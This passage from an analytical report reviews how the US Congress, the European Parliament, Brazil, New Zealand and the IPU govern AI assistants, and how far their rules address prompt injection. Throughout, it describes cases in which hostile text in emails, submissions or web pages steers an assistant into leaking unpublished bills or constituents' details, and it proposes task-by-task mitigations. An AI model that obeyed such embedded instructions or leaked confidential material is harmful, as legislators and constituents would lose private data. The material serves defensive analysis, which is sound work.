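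Most of the staff the Post interviewed didn't know these rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished a breach. One aide had put years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account. Another pasted Claude's answer into the public summary of an amendment and left the time stamp in. Someone who misses a visible time stamp could also miss a false sentence in a fluent summary.

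Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than the Senate, with compulsory training and unannounced spot checks. The Post also describes one automatic limit on output: the House's Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. This may prevent partisan use, but it doesn't stop leaks.

The Post reports that many state legislatures have no AI rules. In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI to handle constituents' email and write legislation. If one assistant were connected to both her email and her drafts, a prompt injection in an email could give an attacker access to her unpublished bills.

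### The European Parliament

In February 2026, the European Parliament switched off AI features built into official devices as a temporary precaution. The features included writing assistants, virtual assistants and tools that summarise web pages. Parliament's IT department couldn't guarantee where they sent data and was still working out what they share with service providers. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that the block covered tablets and smartphones. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*, which draws on internal messages seen by Politico, also lists laptops. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) records no actual harm.

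The block also gave some protection against prompt injection, although that was not the stated reason. A tool that summarises web pages reads text written by strangers, so switching it off closes one route of attack. The Parliament also warned members about outside apps that ask for broad access to their data. That advice helps against both careless providers and injections, because either can do more harm when the app can read more.

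The Parliament then began to build its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of staff, were using AI every day by July 2026. The Parliament wanted them to stop pasting draft laws into public chatbots. The Hub's models include Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, as well as ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, according to *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026). The first three can run on an organisation's own computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic normally provide the other two as online services.

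*European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Parliament was still developing the Hub for confidential material on its own infrastructure. Officials were also writing guidelines based on three principles: disclose the use of AI, keep confidential documents off public platforms and check all output thoroughly. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but elected members don't have to disclose it for speeches or amendments, and binding them may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

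Under these guidelines, a person checks the output for errors. The Parliament had received amendments that cited non-existent laws, and its legal experts once needed two days to show that an AI tool had given a member wrong advice. Someone checking citations might notice a false statement planted by an injection, but they probably wouldn't notice that a link in the same answer contains part of a confidential document.

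The full Parliament has also adopted a report calling for clear rules, transparency and an observatory to help oversee its own use of AI, according to the Czech-language article Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi*. The report's main principle is that AI should support elected members and leave the decisions to them.

### Brazil and New Zealand

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies runs a programme called Ulysses, which analyses and classifies legislative material. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that the Chamber is adding an internal chat assistant and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. The Chamber promises strong security and transparency, but Stokel-Walker gives no details of the safeguards.

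Two of the Chamber's tools do work similar to that of the hypothetical drafting office. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) describes one that reads members' requests for new bills and assigns them to groups of experts. The other finds documents relevant to each request. A member's request may be confidential, and it also contains untrusted content if the member has pasted in a lobby group's proposal. An injection can do little harm through a tool that only chooses among fixed expert groups. The document search needs stricter limits on what it can retrieve, particularly if it covers other members' drafts.

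In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a system that writes first drafts of the notes explaining each clause of a bill. According to Stokel-Walker, the office linked the trial to concerns about relying too much on AI and about data sovereignty, meaning control over where data is held and whose laws apply to it. This task is relatively safe from outside injections if the system reads only a bill written by the office's own drafters. The risk would rise if staff also gave the system submissions or correspondence to help explain a clause's purpose.

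### Guidance for parliaments

The security guideline from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) comes closer to describing prompt injection than any of the rules above. It lists nine kinds of attack on AI systems, including the misuse of AI assistants. In one example, a group with an interest in a matter before parliament attacks a clerk's AI assistant. The guideline also warns that a particular prompt can lead a system to a wrong conclusion. However, it never uses the term "prompt injection" or explains that the documents an assistant reads can carry instructions.

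This omission affects its advice. For assistants that parliaments offer to the public, the IPU recommends at least sanitising prompts before they reach a model. Software that cleaned only the clerk's prompt would miss an injection in a submission. For staff using assistants, the IPU recommends caution about what they share, tighter privacy settings and a review of activity logs. Logs may reveal a leak afterwards, but none of these measures checks an email before the assistant sends it.

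Some of the IPU's general security advice would help more, especially strict role-based access and least privilege. A parliament would have to apply both to the assistant as well as its users. The IPU also recommends at least a basic risk assessment before deployment, which could include an injection test if the assessor knew to ask for one. Its brief for IT managers (IPU) adds audit logging and protection against manipulated models.

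*Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024) sets out 40 guidelines, nine of them on privacy and security. The guidelines are deliberately not tied to any specific AI technology. This keeps them from dating quickly, but an office still has to work out how they apply to an assistant that reads email. By contrast, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that isn't specific to legislatures, names indirect prompt injection as a risk.

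The IPU's collection is the closest thing to a survey of parliamentary systems. It lists about 70 use cases from 12 chambers and parliaments, including 17 for transcription and translation and 21 for bills and amendments. The contributors chose what to submit, so the figures don't measure how common each use is. The use cases describe how a system should work, not how well it performs or resists attack.

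### Worries about the provider and about outsiders

The table compares the safeguards in these rules and projects. "None reported" means that the memo, guideline or press account mentions none, though the legislature may still have some.

| Rules or project | Safeguards | Prompt injection | Output checks | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate memo | Approved tools, government cloud | None reported | None reported | None reported |
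| US House rules | Approved tools, data limits, managers' approval | None reported | People must finalise legislation | None reported |
| European Parliament block | Features switched off | None reported | None reported | Review of data sent to providers |
| European Parliament's planned guidelines | Disclosure, no confidential uploads to public tools | None reported | Users check all output | None reported |
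| Brazil's Ulysses | Unspecified security measures | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| New Zealand trial | Limited trial before any wider use | None reported | None reported | Trial of the drafting tool |
| IPU security guideline | Least privilege, staff caution, logs | Described in part, not named | Review of logs afterwards | Risk assessment before use |

Most of these safeguards address worries that the provider might keep confidential text, train a model on it or have to hand it to a foreign government. A legislature can reduce these risks through contracts, government clouds or its own servers.

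None of these measures stops an outsider from steering the assistant. A model on the Parliament's own computers can still follow an instruction in a submission, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. An in-house platform may increase this risk, because staff will use it for the material they were told to keep out of public chatbots. But a legislature that runs its own platform has more freedom to add a reference monitor or block outgoing connections.

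The Senate memo, the press accounts of House and European Parliament rules, and the IPU security guideline report no test of an assistant against prompt injection and no incident in which an injection succeeded. This is weak evidence that neither has happened. Congress keeps its policies private, and the European Parliament wouldn't name the affected device makers, citing security. According to the Senate memo, Copilot Chat meets federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements, which may involve tests the Senate hasn't published. A successful attack might also have gone unnoticed.

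### Four tasks compared

An office can decide for each task which of the three conditions for a leak to remove, instead of approving an assistant for everything. The following comparison is an analysis and does not describe any legislature's practice.

| Task | Condition to remove | Main work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing public debates | Access to private data | Almost none |
| Summarising submissions beside an unintroduced bill | Access to private data | Automatic comparison with the bill |
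| Drafting amendments inside a closed repository | Exposure to untrusted content | Direct use of outside proposals and web research |
| Answering constituents' email | Access to private data | Replies that draw on casework files |

Transcription is the easiest case because the system needs only the recording and public lists of members' names and bill titles. Witnesses at a public hearing are outsiders, so the recording contains untrusted content, and the system's output must reach the public because the office publishes the transcript. The system would have no access to unpublished speaking notes, which might help it spell technical terms. If the office also transcribes closed meetings, it should use a separate system that shares no memory with the first.

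An injection could still falsify the transcript, so someone should check doubtful passages against the recording. This is harder with live transcripts. In the IPU collection, Canada's House of Commons describes a system meant to produce them with as little delay as possible.

The assistant has to read submissions to summarise them, so it is safer not to give it the farm fuel bill. It could summarise each submission and assign it to a broad, public category such as "fuel taxes". Staff entitled to see the bill would then compare the submissions with it themselves. The categories cannot be as specific as "repeal of farm fuel relief", because the list of categories would then reveal the policy.

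Suppose 100 of the office's 5,000 submissions concern fuel taxes. At three minutes each, staff would need five hours to compare them with the bill. Giving the summaries to a second assistant that can read the bill could save that time, but it would combine the three conditions again because the summaries are still untrusted content.

The office could instead keep the automatic comparison and block the routes by which the assistant could leak the bill. The assistant's only output would be plain text, shown only to someone entitled to read the bill. This would save most of the five hours, but the office would have to find and block every route, and Microsoft missed one in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Withholding the bill is easier to check, because the office can confirm that the assistant has no permission to open it.

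Neither choice prevents a false summary, and human reviewers may miss one. Stokel-Walker reports that the UK government used its Consult tool to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response (79,200 seconds ÷ 50,000), so the experts can't have read every response in full. An office could compare a random sample of summaries with the originals, but a sample of 100 from 5,000 has only a 2% chance of including a given hostile submission.

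Drafting amendments is different because the assistant can't do the job without the confidential bill. The office can instead remove the untrusted content and let the assistant read only enacted law and text written by the drafting team. The drafter would read a farming group's proposal separately and type instructions in their own words, but couldn't ask the assistant to adapt the group's wording or search the web for comparable laws.

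A closed repository may still contain untrusted content, such as memos that quote submissions. Another member's amendment may also be hostile to the bill's sponsor, even though its author works inside the legislature. The office should therefore open only the files needed for each amendment and block outside email and links. It still needs labels to keep one member's draft from another member's staff.

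To answer constituents' email, the assistant must read messages from strangers and send replies. Neither a clerk's approval nor an allow-list can fully prevent a leak, because the attacker may be the person receiving the reply. The office should instead remove the assistant's access to casework files and have it draft from the member's public statements. Replies about pending cases would then take more staff time, because someone would have to find the file and add the details by hand. The House's existing ban on entering constituents' personal information is consistent with this approach.

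Even without the files, an email may contain the sender's medical or tax details. If the assistant reads a hundred messages together, a hostile one could make it copy another constituent's details into the reply. Handling each message in a separate session prevents this, but the assistant cannot compare messages to spot an organised letter-writing campaign. Ordinary software could still count identical messages, though it would miss letters that make the same demand in different words.
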